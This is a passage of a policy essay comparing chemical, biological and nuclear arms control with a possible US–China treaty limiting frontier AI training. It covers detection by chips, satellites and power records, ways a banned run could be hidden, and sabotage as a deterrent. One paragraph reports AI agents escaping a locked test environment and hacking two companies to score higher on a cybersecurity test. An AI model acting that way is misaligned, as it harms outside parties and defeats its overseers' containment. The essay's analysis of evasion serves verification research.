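No government in these cases accepted defeat rather than use a weapon that might have saved it. Price and Tannenwald acknowledge that the United States may never have faced a nuclear decision with its vital interests at stake. Britain did expect to fight for survival in 1940, and it prepared to use gas on its own beaches. The taboo therefore seems real but untested when a government's survival is at stake, which is when it would matter most. It has helped to restrain governments that had other ways to win,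 which is when restraint is easiest.

### Why nobody has fought a war with germs

It is harder to be sure that nobody has used germ weapons. The National Security Council staff warned in 1969 that a secret attack could kill a large part of the American population, and that officials would be unlikely to detect it or identify the attackers.

Small attacks have gone unrecognised. Israeli forces contaminated wells with bacteria during the 1948 war. There were accusations at the time, but the historians Benny Morris and Benjamin Kedar published detailed archival evidence only in 2022. In 1984 a religious sect in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food. Health officials blamed poor hygiene until the sect's leader accused some of his followers a year later. Anthrax infected some 10,000 people in Rhodesia during and after its civil war in the late 1970s. The government had a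 secret chemical and biological programme, and researchers still disagree about whether it caused the outbreak.

A large attack would be much harder to miss than a small one, though people might still argue about its cause. American intelligence agencies agreed that the virus behind Covid-19 was not a biological weapon, but they disagreed about whether it had escaped from a laboratory. Insiders and documents provide better evidence than the lack of suspicious epidemics. They have exposed much of what the Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes did, but have not established that any of the three carried out a large attack. So it is reasonable to believe that no state has used disease on a large scale against an army or a city since 1945. Nobody can confidently say the same about small attacks, or about attacks on crops and livestock.

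Low military value explains most of this record. Nuclear powers have a surer way to destroy cities, rulers fighting rebels prefer gas because it acts at once, and a small state that released germs on a nuclear power would risk its own destruction. Low value explains the Soviet case less well, because Soviet leaders clearly valued germ weapons. But they wanted them for a total war that never came, so a taboo on use was never tested, and any taboo they felt did not extend to possession.

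### How much credit the treaties can take

The BWC did not cause the American renunciation, which came more than two years before states signed it, though the prospect of a treaty may have helped a little. Britain had proposed a draft in 1969, and according to Kissinger's notes, the United States could support it only by limiting its own work to defence. For the many states that had no use for germ weapons, the BWC mainly recorded a decision they had already made. It still matters for those states, because a later government that wanted the weapons would have to break its country's promise.

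The chemical treaties deserve more credit, because they covered a weapon that some armies wanted. American officials thought gas worth keeping in 1969, and President Reagan persuaded Congress to resume production in the 1980s. His successor, George H. W. Bush, cancelled the programme in anticipation of the CWC, according to Mauroni. The treaty was not the only reason, because by then the end of the Cold War had made gas less valuable to the United States. But the treaty led Russia and the United States to destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of a weapon that both had once considered necessary.

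Even so, the bans on biological and chemical weapons are weak evidence about restraint over a technology that governments badly want, as many already want frontier AI. The rules on submarines are a better guide to what happens when a banned method becomes valuable. The United States entered the First World War partly because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning, and in 1930 it signed a treaty that outlawed the practice. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered its own submarines to sink Japanese merchant ships without warning.

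## Whether a hidden frontier AI project would be noticed in time

The more a government wants a banned technology, the sooner others must detect its cheating if a treaty is to hold. With frontier AI, they would usually have to detect a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for months to produce a model. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone with access can copy. No treaty limits training runs today, so Daley imagines one that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any run that uses more than a set amount of computing, and to let a joint inspectorate monitor it. A violation would be a large run that one side kept secret.

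### Where AI falls between germs and uranium

Vaynman and Volpe, whose theory explains why states accept inspectors for some technologies and not others, expect AI to be among the worst cases for inspection. They predict that a military AI system will look much like a civilian one because any signs of its purpose will lie deep in its code. Armed forces and companies are also building AI into many other things, so an inspector who saw enough to judge a system's purpose might learn about weapons and products outside the treaty. They suggest that governments limit what states do with AI instead of what AI they have. Nobody would need to look inside a laboratory, but they concede that other states could respond only after the damage was done. Such a rule would come too late for a model that is dangerous before anyone uses it, for instance because thieves could copy it.

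Their verdict on AI is a forecast, since AI is not among the 24 technologies they scored. It also assumes that a treaty would have to separate military AI from civilian AI. The BWC has that problem because it permits or bans work according to its purpose, but a limit on the size of training runs would apply to everyone, whatever the model was for. Inspectors would only have to tell a large training run from other work on the same chips.

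Under a limit of that kind, frontier AI has more in common with nuclear technology. Nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium because nobody can build a bomb without one or the other, and advanced chips could serve the same purpose for AI. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that few companies make these chips: Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can at present build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex to hide.

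Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made an early comparison between nuclear and AI verification and was cautiously optimistic. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures. An earlier system focused on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though every weapons programme it missed was discovered or ended before producing a bomb. Baker concluded that verifying an AI treaty need be no harder than the work nuclear inspectors already do, provided that states prepare by developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and by starting with a modest system that they could quickly expand.

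The comparison has limits. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nobody has a comparable measurement for the harm an AI model could do. Counting chips also reveals less than counting plutonium. A chip may stay in its registered place while being used to serve customers one week and train a banned model the next, so inspectors would have to monitor how chips are used as well as count them. Daley accordingly places frontier computing between missiles in fixed silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology in how easy it is to monitor.

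### What inspectors would watch

Biopreparat's cover worked because its institutes actually made medicines. An AI company with real customers would have an equally true explanation for its chips, buildings and staff, so each kind of monitoring has to deal with both hidden data centres and banned runs hidden inside known ones.

Inspectors would start with the manufacturers' sales records. By one count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, researchers using public information traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect most of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Governments could demand better records than the public has, but their control of the trade has so far been poor. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that despite American export controls, smugglers had brought chips with the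 computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The H100 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

A company can sometimes buy chips legally, without smugglers, and then put them to a prohibited use. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, the Chinese technology company Tencent has installed H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, at a site where it trains a large model. That very likely breaks American limits on using such chips in large supercomputers. Because the sale itself was legal, an inspector who only compared purchases with deliveries would have found nothing wrong.

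Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need an array of cooling towers, which would look odd because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have even one. A thousand chips need only chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred fit in a shipping container. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

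Whether small sites matter depends on the limit a treaty sets. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The times in the table assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could notice | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
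|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 100–130 MW | A very large site, hard to conceal | 3 days | 10 months |
| **10,000** | About 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 1 month | 8 years |
| **1,000** | About 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 10 months | 80 years |
| **100** | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 8 years | 800 years |

Anyone trying to break a limit of 10²⁷ quickly would need a site that satellites can probably find. If the limit were 10²⁵, a cluster that looks like a hospital from above could break it within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten say a determined state might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, for example by disguising the cooling. Satellites also would not help detect a company breaking the limit in a lawful data centre whose location is already known.

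Electricity records could also fail to reveal a hidden project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which few users need. But some warships carry reactors that produce that much, so a state might power a secret site without drawing on the public grid. A 10 MW AI cluster would be hard to single out, because the world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres of at least that size, besides other steady loads such as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. High electricity use is also normal for companies that sell computing to the public.

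Catching the lawful company therefore requires checking what its chips are doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to do this. The chips could keep secure logs of their work. Devices on the cables between chips could record the traffic. Or sensors could measure power use while a separate, trusted set of chips repeats part of the declared work to check that the results match. They expect that cheats could get round all three until engineers have developed and tested them much further.

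A company with a popular chatbot could disguise banned training as ordinary customer use. It already runs many thousands of chips around the clock to answer customers, and reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, also consists largely of generating answers. An inspector who saw only power use and traffic volumes might mistake the training for customer use. The company could also record one banned run as several small experiments. Inspectors should be able to expose a false entry by repeating a sample of the declared work, but only if they choose the sample themselves and know how much computing the site did in total.

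The remaining evidence comes from people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants and full-time auditors inside companies. None of these measures needs new technology. American regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to an informant's family, which would matter most in an authoritarian state.

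Scher estimates that plausibly tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to track many of them. But the Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people, and Western leaders still did not act until Pasechnik defected. An AI company could divide its work as Biopreparat did, so that most engineers maintained ordinary systems and only a small group knew what the largest run was for. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people would be in a position to defect, though inspectors could read the systems' records without the legal objections that monitoring people would raise.

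The informal essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company might hide a sudden jump in ability produced by AI systems doing AI research. It suggests that the company would have a motive to hide the jump if it took only a few months, but that leaks and foreign spies would be among the main obstacles. A leak becomes more likely as more people know about the work and as the work becomes more important.

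### Why better monitoring can make access harder to agree

To check that a training run stayed below the limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are working on. A rival would also learn from the answers how fast the country could expand its computing in a crisis and which sites serve its intelligence agencies. Verification often conflicts with secrecy, but Daley argues that in AI improving one can make the other worse.

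He reasons that the tools that find cheating also help spies. Even a series of reports confirming only that a laboratory had stayed within the limit could reveal how often it runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and power data, they might reveal its plans. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with a stronger model. A government that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which need more data.

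Better analysis reduces the access that inspectors need (*a* in the access inequality), but it may also reduce the access that a state can safely grant (*b*). Agreement becomes harder if *b* falls faster than *a*.

Daley supports the political part of this argument with the history of nuclear test bans. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but how practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban stressed that a state might succeed in cheating this way, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Deciding how much of this risk a government should accept required political judgment as well as physics.

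The history of missile treaties is evidence against Daley's argument, because better satellites helped make the first limits possible in the 1970s. But countries could use satellites without anyone's permission, and his argument applies to monitoring that depends on data from the inspected side, as any check on workloads would. He describes a mechanism but does not show how strong it would be.

Daley's remedy is "filterability": the equipment should be able to report only whether the rule has been kept, and the inspected country should be able to confirm that it reports nothing else. The OPCW already does something similar with instruments that show only the chemicals relevant to the CWC. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow AI monitoring tasks, but Daley says it is conjecture that the approach would withstand a hostile state. He wants experts from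 both sides to test equipment together before negotiations begin, as a group of scientists did over two decades for the nuclear test ban.

AI inspectors could not wait that long. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states that made a serious effort could check compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. That would involve designing monitoring devices and installing them in the data centres. Until then, a treaty would rely mostly on spies, satellites and informants.

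### How much a state could hide

Published estimates tend to give how much computing a state could hide, not when others would find it. *Plan A*, a 2026 scenario of an agreement between the United States and China by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gives some of the most specific figures. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China's deception and America's checks are competent. On those assumptions, it estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure falls in that range.

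*Introducing Plan A*, a summary of the scenario by one of its contributors, says that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, inspectors would have years to find the project, about as long as Biopreparat stayed hidden.

The long delay comes mostly from an estimate of how much a chip shortage slows research. The forecasters' best guess is that rapid AI-driven progress would take six times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship held at even lower levels of computing power, a project with a twentieth of a leading developer's would need about ten years to do what the leader did in one.

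These estimates could easily be too optimistic. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had taken 3 per cent of the world's computing to China, which is twice the share that *Plan A* expects to stay hidden. But only one of the two governments was trying to stop that smuggling, and under an agreement both would open their records. A reader of *Plan A* also asked what would prevent a secret project from rediscovering the methods that the agreement held back. The forecasters describe their uncertainty about covert projects as substantial, and say that team members had different intuitions.

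The standard of proof matters too. The United States might strongly suspect a hidden AI project long before it had unambiguous evidence, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons program from the early 1980s. Whether that suspicion would count as timely detection depends on whether the government would act on it.

### A run of months in place of a programme of years

Taken at face value, the detection-delay condition makes AI look easier to control than germ weapons. Suppose a banned training run takes six months and others discover it at the end. If a government gives next year 90 per cent of the weight it gives this year, a punishment six months away carries 95 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and a punishment fifteen years away carries 21 per cent.

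But once a cheating state has copied the weights, the other state may be unable to take away its advantage, so discovery would have to come during the training run. With the textbook payoffs, the chance of that would need to be a little over half to deter cheating.

Detection methods that find most long programmes can miss most of those that last only six months. If observers have an independent 20 per cent chance each year of finding a secret programme, they will find 96 per cent of those that last fifteen years but only 11 per cent of those that last six months. To find just over half of the six-month programmes, they would need a 12 per cent chance each month, or nearly 80 per cent a year.

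How hard it would be to notice a hidden training run in time depends on where it takes place. A state that wants a hidden data centre first has to divert chips, put up a building and find power for it, which adds months or years in which others might notice. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors controlled all new chip production, they would only have to search for hidden chips once, when the treaty began. After that, the hidden stock could not grow, and it would shrink as a share of the world's computing power as others bought better chips.

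A company that misuses a known data centre needs no such preparation, but inspectors would already be monitoring the site. If their monitoring devices worked, they could raise an alarm within days. Germ-weapons inspectors have never had such devices, because no instrument in a vaccine factory continuously reports what the staff are growing. The AI inspectorate would still have to decide quickly whether an odd reading was a violation or a fault. The OPCW spent years questioning Syria about the gaps in its declaration, and a training run would be over long before such an exchange ended.

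### How computing loses its value as evidence

Large training runs are currently easier to notice than germ-weapons work because they need so much equipment. This difference will shrink as dangerous models take less computing to train.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better methods reduce the computing a dangerous model needs. A computing limit that covers every such model today would later miss some, unless governments kept lowering it towards amounts too small for satellites to detect. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once university-scale hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, no agreement between governments that distrust each other could work, because anyone could hide the few machines required.

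A ban on research into better methods would be even harder to enforce than a limit on training. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only in large models, so a secret team would still need many chips to find out which of its ideas worked.

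Newer chips also do the same work with less electricity. Performance per watt has been improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At that rate, a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would need about 12 MW with chips five years newer, which is close to the size at which satellites start to miss data centres.

A model can also improve after the training run that inspectors counted. Developers train finished models further on particular skills, so one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets a separate, much lower limit of 10²³ operations on further training. Under the table's assumptions, a hundred H100s would reach that limit in about a month. Many models also give better answers when they have more computing time for each question, and Daley warns that this can add real new abilities without any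 new training run.

Splitting a training run across several sites would also make it harder to detect. Ten clusters of 1,000 chips have as much computing power as one site with 10,000, but each could sit in an unremarkable building. Engineers usually keep a run's chips close together because they exchange so much data, but training methods that need less exchange make it easier to spread the chips out. If the sites belonged to different companies or lay in different countries, each company or country might truthfully report that it had stayed below the limit, and someone would have to notice that the sites were part of the same run. Scher suggests that a treaty might have to ban research on such methods to keep its inspections effective.

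Copied weights do the most damage to this kind of monitoring, because anyone who steals or downloads a model can skip the original training run. Some developers publish their weights, as Meta did with Llama 3 and DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3. A government that wanted a secret military model could start from published weights and pay only for further training. Inspectors would have no large secret run to detect, because a company had already done that training legally.

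## What an AI violator would gain and what could hold it back

Finding one hidden training run does not prevent the next, because a government's decision to start one also depends on what it expects to gain, how others would respond, and what it would lose even if nobody noticed. Strong armies had doubts about gas and saw little use for germs, so they gave them up fairly easily, but a treaty restricting frontier AI would be under much more strain.

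### A banned technology that pays its way

A stock of nerve agent earns nothing in peacetime, and the Soviet germ programme cost billions of roubles without making the country safer. An AI model, by contrast, can write software and help with research even if there is never a war. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential $30 trillion market while preparing to sell shares to the public. Executives have reason to exaggerate, but a government that believed a tenth of these claims would still want the technology.

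A treaty that capped the largest training runs would preserve much of AI's value, since everyone could still use and sell models below the cap. A violator would gain the extra value of a model above it, which could be very large in war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most conflicts, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear those weapons either, because AI might help it find every missile submarine or build a missile defence that works.

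Nobody has such weapons, and they may prove impossible. Hendrycks and his co-authors most fear the route in which AI does AI research without people. Even if thousands of copies of an AI researcher sped up progress only tenfold, one year would bring a decade's advances, and whoever automated research first might stay ahead for years or indefinitely.

### A lead that ends the game

In the repeated game, a cheat collects T until its partner discovers the breach and P afterwards. Suppose instead that cheating has a chance w of producing a lead that nobody can take back, worth L in every later year. Restraint then requires

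$$R \ge T(1-\delta^k) + \delta^k\,[\,wL + (1-w)P\,]$$

The square brackets contain what the cheat can expect each year after discovery, which is L if it won the lasting lead and P if it did not.

The table shows how high the chance of a lasting lead can be before cheating becomes better than complying. It uses the same invented payoffs as before (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), with δ = 0.9 and discovery after six months.

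| Yearly value of a lasting lead (L) | Highest chance at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 50 | 4% |

Faster discovery barely changes these figures if it still comes too late to undo the lead. With L at 20, immediate discovery would raise the limit only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Patience, which made deterrence easier in the original game, does not help much here either, because a government that cares more about the future also values a permanent lead more. A government that weighted every year almost equally would still cheat if its chance of success were above about 10.5 per cent. If success were certain, the threat of later punishment would not deter cheating at all.

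Keeping the promise also becomes more dangerous, because a state whose rival secretly won a lasting lead in AI might never get to respond. Hobbes thought nobody could reasonably accept that position. If the rival had secretly made nerve gas instead, the state could still build up its own stock or buy masks.

### Whether leads last

There is a good case that AI leads are short. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests, four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. Competitors can also learn from a stronger model through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Amodei calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which suggests that copying works.

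Nuclear history supports the same conclusion. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, partly because Soviet spies stole the design, and the United States never managed to use it to control the Soviet Union. If AI leads are equally short-lived, w is close to zero and the ordinary conditions for restraint apply.

But most of the evidence for quick copying comes from companies that sell what they make. A secret project would sell nothing, so rivals could not distil its model and would have to steal the weights or repeat the work. A short delay would also matter more if AI sped up research. At ten times the present pace, a six-month lag would equal five years of today's progress, although the follower would speed up too once it had similar tools. Chips are harder to copy than models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were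 probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export limits when he said this, so he had a reason to say the limits were working.

Nobody knows how long a lead in much stronger AI would last. That uncertainty may encourage restraint, since Daley thinks the two powers are most likely to accept monitoring while neither can be sure that a temporary lead will become a lasting one.

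### Replies open to the injured state

A government that catches another breaking an AI treaty could impose sanctions, cut off the supply of chips, resume its own AI training or attack the violator's project. Sanctions on the United States or China would also hurt the country imposing them. Reports of gas attacks in Ukraine have continued despite heavy sanctions on Russia.

Cutting off chips looks like a more suitable punishment, because a violator needs them and few companies make them. But the United States already keeps its best chips from China, even though China has broken no AI treaty. The most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence is the H200, which AsiaOne describes as Nvidia's second tier. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those on foreign data centres that rent computing to Chinese customers. A punishment deters only if a country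 can avoid it by complying, so Washington would probably have to lift some of these limits under a treaty. A cut-off also wouldn't affect the chips that a violator already owned.

The injured state could also respond by building a comparable model. Members of the CWC may not respond to a chemical attack with chemical weapons, but if an AI treaty had only two parties, either could lawfully suspend it after a serious breach by the other. The threat to build a matching model is believable because the model, unlike a stock of gas, would be useful to the state that built it. But if the treaty was meant to keep such models from existing, this response would add a second one.

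Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on smaller penalties, such as extra inspections or losing access to the other parties' markets. These penalties would suit doubtful cases, like an odd reading from a monitoring device, in which a government would hesitate to abandon the whole agreement.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in treaties. They think armed forces want exactly the abilities a moratorium would ban, and they write, much as Hobbes might have, that states will break treaties without a threat of force behind them. They propose relying instead on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that raced for a monopoly would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished.

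The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers might then secretly spoil the training, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, a government could openly attack the cooling or power supply of a data centre, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a state could protect its largest data centres. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still reach it.

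In the game, sabotage lowers w, the chance of a lasting lead, so it can deter even where later punishment cannot. Suppose an undisturbed project had a 40 per cent chance of winning a lead worth 20 a year. A player would hold back only if that chance were no more than about 10 per cent, so sabotage would have to succeed three times out of four.

Critics doubt that it would be so reliable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), question whether states could see a rival's progress clearly enough, or stop it surely enough, for the threat to deter. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), worries that governments might not have time to react if AI systems began improving themselves quickly. States would therefore have to set the threshold for an attack well before that point, which means attacking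 projects that look much like ordinary commercial ones.

Another weakness of covert sabotage as a deterrent is that the victim may not recognize it. Training runs often go wrong on their own, and Hendrycks and his co-authors count this as an advantage because it hides the attack. But a victim who blames bad luck learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate, and will probably try again.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also says that MAIM needs no lengthy negotiations. But to keep MAIM stable, the paper recommends openness about data centres, a shared understanding of each step of escalation, and formal promises not to fortify AI sites, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited the superpowers' missile defences. These measures amount to a good deal of arms control, and openness about data centres would raise the same fear of spying as any other inspection.

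Despite its name, MAIM would work differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable explosion, whereas a saboteur has to act before any harm is done, on intelligence about a project that may be harmless. Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedents, and they have been as uneven as the penalties for using gas. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites. None of the three countries had a nuclear weapon. The United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but left it alone, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

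States are still more likely to respond to an AI violation than they were to most gas attacks, because they would be defending themselves. The United States and China would each want to stop the other, and both have capable hackers, so fear of covert sabotage might restrain them a little. Missile strikes, however, would risk a nuclear war. For smaller states, the pattern would be closer to that of chemical weapons, since a superpower could wreck their AI projects and they could do little about a superpower's.

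### Harm before anybody uses the model

The taboos on gas and nuclear weapons are mainly taboos on use, which makes sense for weapons that do nearly all their harm when somebody fires them. Germ weapons can do harm before anyone uses them, and an anthrax leak from the Sverdlovsk laboratory killed people living downwind. Some of the harms that people fear from AI could also come during development.

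In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed one such case. Its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A ban on hostile use would not have applied, because no customer was using the agents and nobody had ordered an attack. Such a ban also would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build its successor, which is how Hendrycks and his co-authors think people might lose control of AI. The case for restraint in AI therefore depends largely on whether development can be restrained, and development is where the BWC had its worst failure.

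There is no taboo on developing AI that could restrain a violator. Governments that used gas usually denied it, whereas companies advertise their most powerful models. The stigma against gas also began with a promise in 1899 not to use gas shells, which was easy to make because nobody had yet developed them. Frontier AI, by contrast, already has customers and investors, and armies are adopting it.

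Fear of their own models might restrain developers where shame does not. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a government that handed AI research entirely to AI systems would probably lose control of them. A leader who believed this would expect to lose by cheating even if nobody found out, and that expected loss is the cost c in the game. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

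Leaders who do see the danger may accept it if they fear losing a race. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk of disaster above 10 per cent.

The misuse of finished models is more like the chemical case. A model that writes software can also help a hacker, just as chlorine can supply both a waterworks and an army. Attacks leave victims, so somebody usually notices the harm, though it can be hard to prove who was responsible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests or close an account, as a chemical supplier can turn away a suspicious buyer, but it has no such control over copies that others run from published weights. A ban on use and penalties for offenders could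 help. The threat of retaliation in kind would probably deter less than it did with gas, because states that can hack each other already do.

### Companies that ask for rules

The chemical industry helped negotiators design the CWC's inspections, while American drug companies resisted inspections under the BWC. In 2026 many people in the AI industry asked for rules. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included senior executives. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and said, in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would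 need to pace it.

The letter did not yet ask anybody to slow down. Amodei went further in September, writing that developers must improve their models more slowly. In *Part 2*, published in November, he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

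David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, soon called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios report from December 2026. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Anthropic could afford expensive audits and evaluators more easily than a small competitor could, and a speed limit could help whoever is ahead when it starts. Karpf has a different objection. He agrees that the race is dangerous but asks why a company that is winning it should decide how fast everybody goes.

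A proposal can be good even if it serves the interests of the companies behind it. American chemical manufacturers supported the CWC partly to protect their exports, and the inspections still worked at the sites they covered. A fairer test is whether the rules would bind the companies that propose them, and a legal limit on the pace of AI development, enforced by outsiders, would bind Anthropic. The larger difference from the chemical industry is that AI companies would give up much more. Nerve gas was not an important product for chemical companies, so the treaty required little of them beyond some paperwork and some loss of privacy. AI companies would be slowing down the product on which their value depends.

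AI companies' secrets are more like the drug industry's, since a competitor who saw their methods could copy them. Anthropic has nevertheless started to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, far more than drug companies offered. But a company can choose an evaluator it trusts, whereas a treaty might require it to admit Chinese inspectors. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to allow more openness the more dangerous they think AI is. OpenAI paused its own training after the July hacking incident, which suggests a visible accident can change a company's mind quickly.

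Companies also find it hard to slow down alone, because their competitors would get ahead. The US government could solve that problem within its borders, but it has so far preferred promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety on 29 September. The accord commits them to internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

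### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, agreed to an official dialogue on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they formally set it up, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. Each side could also tell the other how it tests advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that neither has promised to slow down.

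After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. This is a rule about use, and a breach would be harder to see than a gas attack, because a country under missile attack cannot tell whether an officer or a computer chose the target. Even an honest government could satisfy the rule by having an officer approve a computer's list of targets without checking it.

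Wider limits seem far off. At the same meeting, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs the main unresolved issue.

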